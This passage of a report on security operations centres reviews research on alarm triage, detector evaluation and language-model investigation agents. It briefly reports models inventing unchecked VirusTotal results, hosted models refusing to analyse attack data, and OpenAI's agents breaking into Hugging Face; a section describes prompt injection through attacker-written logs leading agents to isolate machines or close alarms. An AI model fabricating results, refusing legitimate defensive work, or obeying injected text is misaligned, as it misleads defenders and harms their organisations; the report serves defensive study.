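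According to the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), a typical SOC has about ten full-time staff. If each works 40 hours a week, doing nothing but checking alarms, and spends ten minutes on each one, the team can check roughly 340 a day. That is enough for the median SOC, but one with several thousand alarms a day needs software to handle most of them. At the supercomputing centre, for instance, a router blocked many attackers automatically.

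Recent surveys suggest that security teams leave many alarms uninvestigated, but the figures come from vendors with an interest in the results. In a Ponemon Institute survey commissioned by Crogl, which sells AI for security teams, SOCs investigated less than half of their alarms each day (TechSpective, 2026). Another vendor, Prophet Security, surveyed 250 professionals and found that 28% of alarms were not investigated, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026). In the same survey, 60% of respondents said that an alarm nobody had investigated later turned into a serious incident.

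SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), also vendor-sponsored, cites the 2025 SANS survey for the claim that nearly half of all alarms go uninvestigated. Crowley's report on that survey does not contain the figure, so the exact share is uncertain, but the staffing calculation makes a large backlog plausible for busy SOCs.

Analysts can also misjudge the alarms they read. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 SOC employees judged real alarms from their own workplace. They got 83% right, but could rarely give a correct reason. If they did equally well on alarms caused by real attacks, they would dismiss about one in six of them.

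Frequent false alarms may make such mistakes more likely. Axelsson drew on studies of power stations and factories, which suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm system well before half of its alarms are false, but had no experiments on security staff. When intruders broke into the American retailer Target in 2013, a new detection tool raised an alarm about their malware. Target's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the tool.

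### The cost of fewer alarms

An overloaded team can raise the detector's threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more malicious events. Suppose that in the company with 10 million events, the scores of harmless events follow a bell curve, and the scores of malicious events follow the same curve, shifted four standard deviations higher. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector catches about eight of the ten malicious events and raises 10,000 false alarms. If the team raises the threshold until only 100 false alarms remain, the detector catches about four malicious events, and at 10 false alarms it catches about two.

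Raising the threshold can still be the right choice. A team that can read 100 alarms a day would probably find no attack in a random hundred of the original 10,000. With the higher threshold, it can read nearly all of the alarms, including most of the four real ones. The higher threshold also removes about four other real alarms, but the team would almost certainly not have read those anyway. Losing them matters more if the team later gets more staff or better software and doesn't lower the threshold.

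Exclusions in written rules show how long such decisions can last. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because people usually review a rule when it raises too many alarms, and an excluded event no longer raises any. Companies' private rules may have a different history, but the same incentive applies to them.

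Merging repeated alarms loses information too. At the supercomputing centre, the monitoring software combined many scans by one attacker into a single alarm and left out the list of targets. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of alarms. They recovered many of the missing targets from connection logs, which the centre keeps for just two years.

Many teams also use severity labels to decide which alarms to skip. Uetz and colleagues tested how well these labels separate real alarms from false ones in eight datasets, mostly from simulated company networks. The average AUROC was 0.72, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Labels worked almost perfectly in two datasets but were close to useless in three, including the one from a real company. Rankings that were also based on what else had happened on the same machine did better.

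Intezer, which sells software that investigates alarms automatically, analysed 25 million alarms and found that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents, and nearly 2% of those on endpoints, began with a low-severity or informational alarm. The Hacker News (2026) estimates that this amounts to about 54 missed threats a year at an average organisation with 450,000 alarms. That figure makes sense only as 1% of about 5,400 confirmed incidents, because 1% of all 450,000 alarms would be 4,500.

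If Intezer's figures are right, more than 98% of confirmed incidents began with an alarm rated above low severity, so a team with little time is right to read those alarms first. But the figures count only incidents that began with a low-severity alarm. They don't measure how often a low-severity alarm would have helped an analyst understand a more severe one, for example by showing which account the intruder had used an hour earlier.

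## What do language models add to sorting and linking alarms?

A language model can look up facts that an alarm leaves out, such as who owns a machine or whether engineers were working on it, and use them to judge whether several weak signals belong to one attack. In tests, models have dismissed most false alarms, but many of the same setups also dismissed at least a third of the alarms caused by attacks.

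### How weak signals add up

Correlation is useful because independent signals multiply each other's weight. Suppose the odds that a machine is compromised are 1 to 10,000 on any given day, and three weak signals appear on it: an unfamiliar process, a login to a machine it has never contacted before, and an unusually large upload. If each signal is 20 times likelier when the machine is compromised, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 20 three times:

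(1 / 10,000) × 20 × 20 × 20 = 0.8

Odds of 0.8 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.8 / 1.8, or 44%. One alarm alone would give only 0.2%, so a busy analyst could reasonably skip any one of them but should investigate the three together.

On a harmless machine, though, the three signals often have a single cause. Suppose each signal appears on 2% of harmless days and on 40% of days with an intruder. If the signals were independent, all three would appear together on about eight harmless days in a million. But if a maintenance job runs on 1% of days and always causes all three, they appear together on about 1% of harmless days and about 7% of days with an intruder. The combination is then only 7 times likelier under attack, so the probability of an attack is about 0.07%. That is lower than for one signal alone, because the maintenance job so often causes all three.

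If the maintenance schedule shows that the job ran that day, the signals are not evidence of an attack and the probability goes back to 0.01%. If the job did not run, the probability is about 86%. Software that adds up alarms without checking the schedule can badly overestimate or underestimate that probability, and the telemetry seldom includes the schedule.

HOLMES, an earlier system, links events into attack steps without a language model. It uses written rules to trace events from untrusted outside addresses. Sun and colleagues cite results in which it found 74% to 98% of malicious items in parts of a standard dataset but only 23% in data from industry, mainly because some malicious processes there never contacted an outside address directly. A language model can instead choose which link to follow in each case.

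### From alarm to verdict

Language-model pipelines vary, but most follow the steps an analyst would. In the case of the intruder on the billing program's machine, software first groups alarms that share a machine or account and are close in time, so the burst of secret reads, the new command shell and the outside connection become one case. Prewritten rules then remove familiar false alarms. Elastic recommends using ordinary code for this step and giving the model only the ambiguous cases, because paying a model to reason about familiar false alarms is a waste.

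A language model can work as an agent that fetches context, using tools that each run one kind of search. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou (2026) describe an agent they built for a university's security operations center. In one case, a computer on the university's network set off an alarm by contacting a domain linked to malware. The agent found the connection in the network logs and looked up the domain on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security products, where 17 of 95 products flagged it. The agent then traced the connection to an internal address, the address to a device, and the device to its owner. It concluded that the computer was probably compromised and recommended isolating it.

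The next step is to decide whether each alarm needs action. CORTEX (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) sends each alarm through one or more of seven set procedures. One checks whether an account has logged in from two places too far apart for the time between the logins. If any procedure finds a reason to act, the alarm goes to a person. Otherwise, CORTEX records why the alarm needs no action: the behaviour was expected, the rule or the data was faulty, or there was too little evidence to tell. Some pipelines also set a severity, which should depend on both how likely the attack is and what the intruder could reach.

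Software needs a confidence score to act on a verdict, but language models that reason step by step are poor at supplying one. After its reasoning, such a model assigns a probability close to 1 to the word that states its verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, therefore trained a second model to estimate from the reasoning how likely the verdict is to be correct.

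The pipeline sends alarms that look real or uncertain to an analyst, along with the evidence. It may close the rest, and nobody is likely to look at those again. In Elastic's product, automatic closing is off by default. If the customer turns it on, it closes only alarms judged false with a confidence above a level the customer sets. Hugging Face was using a language model for triage when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hosted models later refused to analyse the attack data.

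### SHIELD

A language model can also search logs for attacks directly instead of starting from another detector's alarm. SHIELD, which Sun and colleagues published in July 2025, is one of the most fully tested systems that do this. The main obstacle is the size of the logs. One of SHIELD's test logs contains about 33 million tokens, the word fragments that models read, while GPT-4o could read only 128,000 at a time. Models also did badly when Sun and colleagues simply gave them logs to read. The models identified a password-stealing tool by its file name but missed an attack program that the intruder had renamed, and they often labelled harmless but uncommon activity as malicious.

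SHIELD therefore narrows the log first. It scores each event with its masked autoencoder and, as in AIRTAG, a boundary learned from harmless events. It then divides the log into 30-minute windows and scores each window by the average score of its most unusual 10% of events. It keeps up to three windows that score higher than the average harmless window.

These windows can still hold more than a million events, so the software merges repeated events into one line with a count and the times of the first and last. The language model reads the lines and picks out suspicious commands. The software follows links from those commands to other processes, files and addresses until it has about 500 events, then adds a record of how often the same commands appeared during normal operation. The model then writes an account of the attack, assigns the steps to ATT&CK tactics and lists the malicious items,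 and the software finds every matching entry in the log.

Sun and colleagues tested SHIELD on 16 sets of logs from staged attacks. Three come from an exercise by DARPA, the US military's research agency, three were released with the detector NodLink, and ten belong to a collection called ATLASv2. They compared SHIELD with five earlier detectors but ran each of those on only one of the three groups. For the first two groups, their counts of malicious processes, files and addresses give these results:

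| Logs | SHIELD precision | SHIELD recall | Compared with | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA CADETS | 100% | 32% | Orthrus | 52% | 34% |
| DARPA THEIA | 96% | 55% | Orthrus | 41% | 21% |
| DARPA TRACE | 99.6% | 96% | Orthrus | 2% | 0.4% |
| NodLink HW17 | 88% | 44% | NodLink | 3% | 31% |
| NodLink HW20 | 79% | 58% | NodLink | 8% | 89% |
| NodLink WIN10 | 41% | 21% | NodLink | 14% | 67% |

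SHIELD's advantage is its precision. On the DARPA logs, a detector called Flash found more than 90% of the malicious items but flagged between 17,000 and 73,000 harmless ones. SHIELD flagged at most three harmless items in each of those logs. SHIELD missed over 40% of the malicious items in five of the six data sets, though an analyst who has a correct account of part of an attack can often find the rest. It did worst on WIN10, where three attacks overlapped.

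On ATLASv2, SHIELD's precision was above 91% and its recall was between 60% and 93%. The comparison with AIRTAG on this data is unreliable because, in all ten sets, the published number of attack events for one detector is the number of harmless events for the other. In one set, AIRTAG's results have 1,441 attack events and SHIELD's have 921, so the scoring must be wrong for at least one of them.

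A person might also make some of SHIELD's mistakes. It flagged a harmless program because someone had downloaded it with a Windows tool that intruders also use. It also flagged a standard Windows process because it made encrypted connections to unfamiliar addresses.

A SHIELD investigation cost between 3 and 5 cents and took from under a minute to just over five minutes. The published precision does not measure how often SHIELD would report an attack when there was none, because all 16 sets contained an attack and SHIELD instructs the model to describe one. The first filter would not prevent false alarms on a day without an attack, because many harmless windows score above the harmless average.

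### Tests on alarms from working SOCs

Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on part of a collection of several thousand investigation records from companies' SOCs. For alarms that needed action, CORTEX had an F1 score (an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are high) of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single model with the same tools. The reported false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but by their description they calculated it from the alarms that the system dismissed, so it is not a false-positive rate in the usual sense. CORTEX took about two and a half minutes per alarm and used nearly six times as many tokens as the single model. Several of the researchers work for Fluency Security, which sells SOC software.

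Khanna and colleagues at the security company CrowdStrike trained a 30-billion-parameter model on human-labelled, real-world alarms from Windows machines. It judged 82.6% of test alarms correctly. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* reports that leading general-purpose models scored between 55% and 71% on the same task. By the company's figures, the system could automatically close 64.8% of false alarms at a threshold where 98% of its closures were right, so one closed alarm in 50 was real. That proportion would be smaller in a SOC where real alarms are rarer than in the test set, but the system would still wrongly close the same share of real alarms.

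Banstola and colleagues handled eight real cases both by hand and with an agent, which took 105 minutes and 68 minutes in total. Whichever method came second had an advantage, because the researcher already knew the case. On first attempts alone, the average was about 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the agent. That is a similar saving, but it compares two different groups of four cases. The researchers had also built the agent themselves.

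Simpler machine learning can save a lot of work too. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that learns from analysts' past decisions which alarms to hide. Over six months in a real SOC, it cut the alarms analysts saw by 61%, with a false-negative rate of 1.36% over millions of alarms. None of the language-model studies offers evidence this strong from daily use, and *From Hype to ROI* found that the evidence on cost savings from language models was still indirect. However, a system like AACT needs frequent retraining and can't investigate an unfamiliar alarm.

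### Real alarms closed by mistake

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) examines why models dismiss real attacks. The researchers replayed four days of recorded company activity, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM. They gave 1,247 alarms, 225 of them from the attack, to five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. The best design dismissed 40.4% of the attack alarms and the worst 70.2%.

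Many of these mistakes followed searches that found nothing. One design, which chooses each search after seeing the last result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alarms when none of its searches returned a record, but only 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may mean only that the search used the wrong name or hour. Asking the model to review its own work added more errors than it removed. In one design the review corrected 16 verdicts and changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and in another it corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong.

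Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which splits the work among several agents. One investigates the alarm and commits to a verdict. A second challenges that verdict using only the evidence, without seeing the first agent's reasoning. A third makes the decision, and may close an alarm only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the search has been thorough enough. AIDA dismissed only 3.1% of the attack alarms, sent 18.4% of all alarms to analysts, and cost about 11 cents per alarm.

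This is a large improvement, but the test was easier than it looks. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alarms and no harmless ones. A program that escalated every alarm from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alarms and escalated no harmless ones, slightly outperforming AIDA. Nobody would have known in advance which rules to choose, but with so many attack alarms coming from these two, the test mostly measured whether an agent could recognise one kind of web scanning. AIDA missed all three alarms from another kind of scanning and one of the two from an intruder gaining higher permissions. In a second staged attack with more varied steps, it caught 19 of 20 attack alarms.

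AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alarms. At the same rates, a SOC with 10,000 alarms a day, 10 of them real, would have about 127 left to read, including nearly all of the real ones. More than nine in ten of those 127 would be false, but a team of ten could read that many. The model would cost about $1,100 a day.

Other tests also show a trade-off between reducing work and missing attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model closed about 90% of false alarms, cutting them from 33 a day to 3. But it also closed every alarm for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the detector had caught. According to Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow*, GPT-5-mini caught every malicious case in 100 runs of the fixed workflow from *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026). But it called every harmless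 case uncertain, so a person would have had to check them all.

Language models score higher when they are given the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50 attacks and 46 of 50 false alarms in one dataset. The test gave it the network traffic recorded for each alarm, whereas Tsegai and colleagues' agents had to search for the evidence.

Human review is the usual safeguard, but it can weaken over time. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC staff for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, and the staff rated excessive trust in the model as the most serious of five risks. One manager expected people to skip a review, see nothing go wrong, and skip it again. Spot checks also help little, because so few of the closed alarms are real.

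### Changing verdicts, invented details and missing context

Language models can give different answers to the same question, which worries people who are used to written rules. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," one security tester told Thurner and colleagues. Whether the answers vary depends on the model. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, one small model gave identical verdicts on all 169 alarms when rerun with randomness turned off, but Gemini 4 sometimes gave different ones when it reasoned first. Running a model several times and taking the majority verdict won't correct an error that it makes every time. One design tested by Tsegai and colleagues used the majority of three runs and still dismissed 54.2% of attack alarms.

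The choice of searches may matter more than randomness. Tsegai and colleagues' five designs used the same model and data. Together they caught 199 of the 225 attack alarms, but only 32 were caught by all five.

Invented details are easier to control than errors of judgment. Elastic warns of models that report a clean result from VirusTotal without looking the file up. Software can catch this by recording every search and checking that each event cited in a verdict exists in the log. In AIDA, an ordinary program runs the searches and records the results, so the model cannot make them up unnoticed. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, no answer cited an event missing from the evidence, but the model still closed many real alarms because it misjudged genuine evidence.

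Missing context is harder to fix because the company may not have it in a form that software can read. A manager told Thurner and colleagues about a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. The model hadn't been given the backup schedule, just as the correlation example went wrong without the maintenance schedule. Tsegai and colleagues suggest connecting the agent to records of planned maintenance and of each machine's purpose. Nearly all of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees mentioned retrieving documents for the model as a remedy, but only one reported doing so.

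Sometimes the agent doesn't read the available evidence. In one of Banstola and colleagues' cases, an alarm reported a database attack that used the command "REVERSE". The agent relied on the alarm's description and the sender's bad reputation, judged the attack real and recommended isolating the web server. When the analyst told it to look at the traffic, it found a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name and changed its verdict.

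### Text that the attacker wrote

Intruders choose much of the wording that ends up in telemetry, including file names, commands, web requests and emails. A language model that reads this text may treat part of it as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Intruders can deceive ordinary detectors too, but those don't follow instructions written in the logs. Thurner and colleagues had left such attacks off their list of risks, but many interviewees brought them up.

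*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each. The models had to read evidence that included attacker-written text, and they could isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. They acted on details found only in the attacker's text in 0% to 25% of incidents, depending on the model and the type of text. Wrong actions of any kind were more common. GPT-5.2 took at least one in 82.5% of incidents and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 45%, although all four models identified the real threat when they acted. Newer models may do better, but a company that lets a model isolate machines should expect it to isolate some harmless ones.

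SHIELD's tests cover only a small part of this risk. Sun and colleagues assumed that an intruder could not tamper with the recorded logs or the model. They did add up to 4,000 fake events to one log, imitating normal activity to make malicious items resemble harmless ones. SHIELD then found 14 malicious items instead of 15 and raised three false alarms. The fake events were not written to influence a language model.

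Limiting the model's tools reduces the damage an intruder can do through it. If the model can only request preset searches and write notes, as in AIDA, an intruder can't use it to shut down a server. The model can still reach the wrong verdict, so if the pipeline closes alarms automatically, an intruder may be able to get the alarm about their own intrusion closed. A written rule that sends certain alarms to a person, whatever the model concludes, would prevent this for at least those alarms.

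## Do these detectors catch attacks they have not seen before?

These detectors sometimes catch attacks they have not seen before, partly because most new attacks include familiar steps. How often they do so is unclear, because many published tests used flawed data or gave the detector information it would not have in practice. When researchers removed these advantages or moved a detector to another network, its scores usually fell, sometimes to the level of guessing.

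### New vulnerabilities, techniques and chains

An attack may be new because it exploits a software vulnerability that is not yet publicly known. It may carry out a step using a technique that ATT&CK does not describe. Or it may combine known techniques into a new chain, as the attack on Hugging Face did with known kinds of weakness.

New vulnerabilities are by far the most common kind of novelty in attacks. Researchers and companies publish tens of thousands a year, while ATT&CK lists only 222 techniques for attacks on company networks. An intruder who gets in through a new vulnerability therefore usually uses known methods afterward. Suppose a billing program has an unknown flaw that lets an outsider run commands on its machine. No signature describes the flaw, so the first request gets through. The intruder then starts a command shell from the billing program, downloads a tool and looks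 for passwords. A written rule against server programs starting command shells would raise an alarm when the shell starts, whatever the flaw was. A provenance detector might raise one too, because the billing program had never started a shell before.

This doesn't help if the vulnerability alone gives the intruder what they want. For example, a flaw in a file-sharing server might let anyone download every file on it. The telemetry would then show successful downloads, and only their number or destination might look odd.

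What a detector can notice depends on its type:

| Detector | New vulnerability | New technique | New chain of known techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Only the later steps | Only if it matches an existing pattern | Single steps, but not the link between them |
| Supervised model | Only the later steps | Only if it resembles a labelled attack | Single steps |
| Counts and outliers | If it changes something the detector measures | If it changes something the detector measures | Only if a step is unusual in itself |
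| Sequence model | If the program writes unusual log entries | If it changes the order of entries | If the steps appear in the same log |
| Provenance graph | If the program starts or contacts something new | If it creates unusual interactions | If the steps are on the same machine |
| Language model | From traces of the later steps | If the evidence reveals its purpose | If it can search the telemetry for every step |

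Detectors that evaluate one event at a time have the most trouble with a new chain of attack steps, because each step may be something an administrator does every week.

### Sommer and Paxson's objection

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) made the classic argument against relying on anomaly detection to catch new attacks. They asked why companies rarely used machine learning to detect network intrusions, although researchers had studied it for years and it worked well for tasks such as filtering spam. Their main answer was that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its examples than things unlike them. A spam filter learns from both spam and wanted mail, so it only has to decide which a new message resembles more. An anomaly detector usually has examples of normal activity only, and has to treat everything else as suspicious. That would work if the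 examples covered all normal activity, but in a real network they never do.

Sommer and Paxson expected machine learning to be better at finding variations of known attacks than at finding unknown attacks, which is the task people most want anomaly detection to do.

Sommer and Paxson also argued that unusual activity is not necessarily malicious, as the false alarms about nightly backups show. Mistakes in intrusion detection also do more harm than mistakes in, say, a bookshop's recommendation software, where a bad suggestion is almost harmless. They advised researchers to look for a narrow class of attacks and to find out what their detectors had actually learned.

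Later evidence supports the point about unusual activity. Xiao and colleagues examined false alarms on the customer's machine whose activity changed daily. About half of the false alarms from two detectors concerned activity that was in the training data but rare. For example, a standard Windows process ran more than 2,000 different scripts to collect hardware information. Other false alarms came from a user downloading many images during an online meeting.

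Flagging unusual activity can still reveal an attack. In Xiao and colleagues' cryptocurrency-mining case, NodLink flagged 86% of the malicious processes without any examples of attacks, but it also flagged almost 40,000 harmless ones. Most of the harmless ones were repeated runs of the same programs. With repeats removed, one run of the test left 112 malicious items and 321 harmless ones. An analyst could check that many, but they came from one day on one machine, and the service covered about 10,000 machines.

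Language models can partly explain what an unusual event means. Xiao and colleagues gave one the encoded commands from the mining attack. The model decoded them, explained each step, and identified the script they downloaded as a known mining script. It needed no baseline for the machine and no earlier attack on it. But it recognised something people had already written about, so the example fits Sommer and Paxson's view that machine learning is good at finding familiar activity. Attacks that are new to one company are often known elsewhere, and language models may help most with these.

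Some evidence also supports the advice to keep detectors narrow. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, trained models to sort network traffic into several kinds of attack. On one dataset, a general model recognised 0.2% of the traffic from floods of requests meant to overload a server. A model trained to detect only these floods found 68% of that traffic, although half of its alarms were false.

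### Test data that give the answer away

Researchers have known for years that tests of security software can mislead. In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), a shorter version of a 2022 paper, Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Every paper contained at least three, and 90% used data that were at least partly unrepresentative of the real problem. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors, and 92% of those who replied agreed that security researchers often test their systems only in the laboratory.

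Arp and colleagues showed how easy a dataset can be in an experiment of their own, which compared Kitsune, a detector for network traffic, with a simple rule. Kitsune takes 115 measurements of each packet and passes them through a group of autoencoders. The rule counted packets over ten seconds and raised an alarm if the count was far outside the normal range. Kitsune's test data covered about two hours on a small network infected with Mirai, malware that spreads between internet-connected devices. The two did about equally well overall, and the rule did better at low false-positive rates. The attack was obvious from the volume of traffic alone. Harmless traffic also seemed to stop when the attack began, which would not happen on a real network.

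KDD Cup 99, the oldest of the popular datasets, comes from a 1999 competition and consists of simulated traffic. Campos notes that researchers still cite it widely, although it has many redundant records and far more examples of some attacks than others. Redundant records make a test easier because the model may have memorised nearly identical records during training.

Bad data can make a detector look worse than it is, as well as better. In CIC-IDS2017, a collection of staged attacks and ordinary traffic from 2017, the software that grouped packets into connections made mistakes, and some connections have the wrong label. Other researchers later rebuilt the dataset from the original traffic. In Campos's strictest test, the best F1 score was 0.596 on the original data and 0.949 on the corrected version.

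A related dataset from 2018 includes cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in visitors' browsers. People usually recognise such attacks from the text of a web request, but this dataset records only features such as timing and size. Campos's models still caught a surprisingly large share of them. Campos suspects the models detected a side effect of how the dataset's creators had staged the attacks. If so, the models would probably miss the same kind of attack carried out with a different tool.

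Researchers test most provenance detectors on the DARPA datasets, which have artificial background activity and conspicuous attacks (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025, *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*). In one of these datasets, CADETS, almost 225,000 processes share only 130 different command strings, and a few simple commands account for most of the processes (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026, *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*). With so little variety in the background activity, almost anything an intruder brings to such a machine will look new.

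Researchers also disagree about which items in the data should be labeled malicious. Some counted everything within two steps of an attack, or everything that descended from a hijacked program, which gave them thousands of malicious items in a dataset. Bilot and Pasquier's team went through the DARPA records by hand and found between 41 and 123. The difference can completely change a result. Moon and colleagues scored one set of alarms from a detector called MAGIC against two published lists of malicious items. MAGIC's precision was 94% with the longer list and below 0.1% with the shorter one. They did not try to decide which list was right.

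### Answers that leak into the detector

In a fair test, developers don't use the test data until the detector's design is final. Arp and colleagues found that 73% of the papers they reviewed at least partly broke this rule.

Network researchers most often put the same attacks in both the training and test data by splitting the records at random. CIC-IDS2017 contains 13,832 connections from a tool that guesses passwords. If a researcher puts a random 70% of the records into training, the model trains on roughly 9,700 of these connections and is tested on the remaining 4,100, which are nearly identical. This measures how well the model recognises an attack it was trained on, and gives little evidence of how well it would detect a new one.

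Campos compared random splits with a stricter test that held out a whole attack, or a whole day of attacks, at a time. On CIC-IDS2017, the best F1 score for telling attacks from harmless traffic fell from 0.997 with random splits to 0.596 in the stricter test, where the best model missed more than half of the malicious connections. Campos also changed the models' settings and reduced the amount of harmless training data for the stricter test, so the change in split may not explain the whole fall.

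Some of the held-out attacks came from tools absent from the training data, though the models had seen other tools with the same purpose. The models were therefore poor at recognising even a new version of a familiar attack, the task Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning would do best. But on the corrected dataset, the best model found 91% of the malicious connections under the same strict rules, with 99% precision. That is the most encouraging result in Campos's work, although the attacks and the harmless traffic still came from the same small test network.

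Information can also leak from the test data when researchers choose settings. A neural network sometimes gets worse after improving during training, so researchers save several versions. If they pick the version or threshold that does best on the test data, they have used the test labels. Moon and colleagues examined the published code of nine provenance detectors and found that the code for four used the test labels to choose a model or a threshold. Two of the four were Orthrus and Velox, from a group that had criticised other detectors for learning from test data.

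To measure how much picking the version with the best test result raises scores, Moon and colleagues trained 160 models in four configurations and compared that version of each model with the final one. They used a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a detector finds every attack with few false alarms. The average was 0.16 to 0.33 lower for the final version. The detectors ranked in the same order either way, so a flawed test may still show which of two detectors is better, even if both scores are too high.

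MAGIC had further data leakage. Its training data included events from after the test period, and its code used a list of malicious items to remove interactions with them before training. A company would not have the future events or the list.

### Training on one network and testing on another

A detector that has learned what attacks look like in general should still work on another network. Several recent studies have tested this:

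| Test | Measure | Same environment | Different environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial devices, first new network | F1 | 0.97 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Industrial devices, second new network | F1 | 0.97 | 0.09–0.13 |
| Five provenance detectors, another Windows machine | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| The same detectors, trained on Linux and tested on Windows | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.49 |

The first two rows come from Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*. They trained four small models on labelled traffic from a test network of industrial and household devices, then had them classify traffic from two other networks without further training.

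On the second new network, 7.3% of the traffic was malicious, so flagging traffic at random would have given a precision of 7.3%. The models' precision was between 5.0% and 7.2%, slightly worse than random. One of them found 98% of the attacks, but only because it flagged about 99% of the harmless traffic too.

The models had relied mostly on the type of network port, a number that usually indicates which service a connection is for. In the training data, 40.5% of the malicious traffic had no destination port, compared with only 0.42% and 0.09% on the two new networks. Hakim and colleagues had replaced exact port numbers with four broad groups to prevent such shortcuts, but the models still learned a shortcut from the groups.

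Their test was hard because they could use only 16 simple features to compare three datasets with different formats, and four of those were missing from the second new network. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) has a similar limitation. It describes models that did well on one dataset and badly on another, including one that found only 5.4% of the attacks, but the two datasets shared only seven features. Models trained on richer features might do better on new networks.

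Hakim and colleagues also retrained the models on some labelled traffic from the first new network. With about 15,000 labelled examples, one model's F1 score rose from 0.17 to 0.64, but another's did not improve. Few companies have thousands of labelled attacks from their own network, so even the successful result would be hard to reproduce.

Campos's results were more mixed. A model trained on the 2017 data had an F1 score of 0.78 on the 2018 data, about the same as the best model trained on the 2018 data in the stricter test. But models trained on the 2018 data scored at most 0.46 on the 2017 data. The two datasets contain many of the same attack tools, so the first result may mean that training on the same tools helped as much as training on the same network.

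The table's last two rows are averages from Xiao and colleagues, who tested detectors that learn only from harmless activity. They attacked a clean Windows test machine and compared detectors trained on that machine with detectors trained on a customer's Windows machine or on a Linux server. An AUROC of 0.49 is no better than guessing. But in the reverse test, where detectors trained on the Windows machine had to find an attack on the Linux server, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.64. Xiao and colleagues attribute some of this rise to the Windows data being more varied. A detector may therefore do better when trained on good data about normal activity on another machine than on poor data from the machine it protects.

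These tests are harsher than the conditions many companies face, because a company that trains a detector on its own telemetry does not need it to work anywhere else. The results matter more for a vendor that trains one model for all its customers, or for a company with too many machines to give each its own baseline. Xiao and colleagues, for example, studied services with about 15,000 machines between them and judged a separate detector for each machine too expensive. The failures also help explain the high scores in ordinary tests, since a model that has learned the usual patterns of one network can score very well there even if it has learned little about attacks.

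### Provenance detectors under equal conditions

In two papers presented at USENIX Security 2025, Bilot, Pasquier and their co-authors tuned every provenance detector they tested in the same way and scored them all against the team's hand-checked labels. Earlier researchers had often tuned their own system carefully but left competing systems at their default settings. The experiments comparing eight systems took more than 453 days of computing time.

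The most common problem was that detectors located attacks too imprecisely. Many flagged a large region of the graph, or a period of time, and left the analyst to search through thousands of items. *ORTHRUS*, one of the two papers, gives this effort as the main reason companies have been reluctant to adopt detectors with near-perfect published scores. Retraining the same detector with the same settings could also produce a very different score.

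Orthrus still flagged at least one malicious item in every attack, although it had trained only on harmless activity. Velox, the simple neural network from the other paper, did about as well on CADETS. It uses program names, file names and network addresses, and ignores the wider shape of the graph. Bilot and Pasquier had not expected text alone to work so well, and the result made them question whether the DARPA data were realistic.

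Guerra and colleagues followed up on this question in August 2026. They chose thresholds and model versions without using the test period, left out known recording errors, and ran each learned detector five times on four DARPA datasets. They also included a simple detector that raised an alarm for any process not on a list of every program name and path in the training data.

The list had the best average F1 score on all four datasets at the chosen thresholds, but its scores ranged from only 0.006 to 0.273, so it came first mainly because the other detectors did poorly. In its best result, on the THEIA dataset, it found about 60% of the malicious processes, and 18% of its alarms were correct. On CADETS, 88% of Velox's alarms were correct on average, but it found so few of the malicious processes that its F1 score was 0.007. An F1 score that counts every process in an attack is a strict measure,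 because a few correct alarms can be enough to start an investigation, but an analyst would then have to find nearly everything else by hand.

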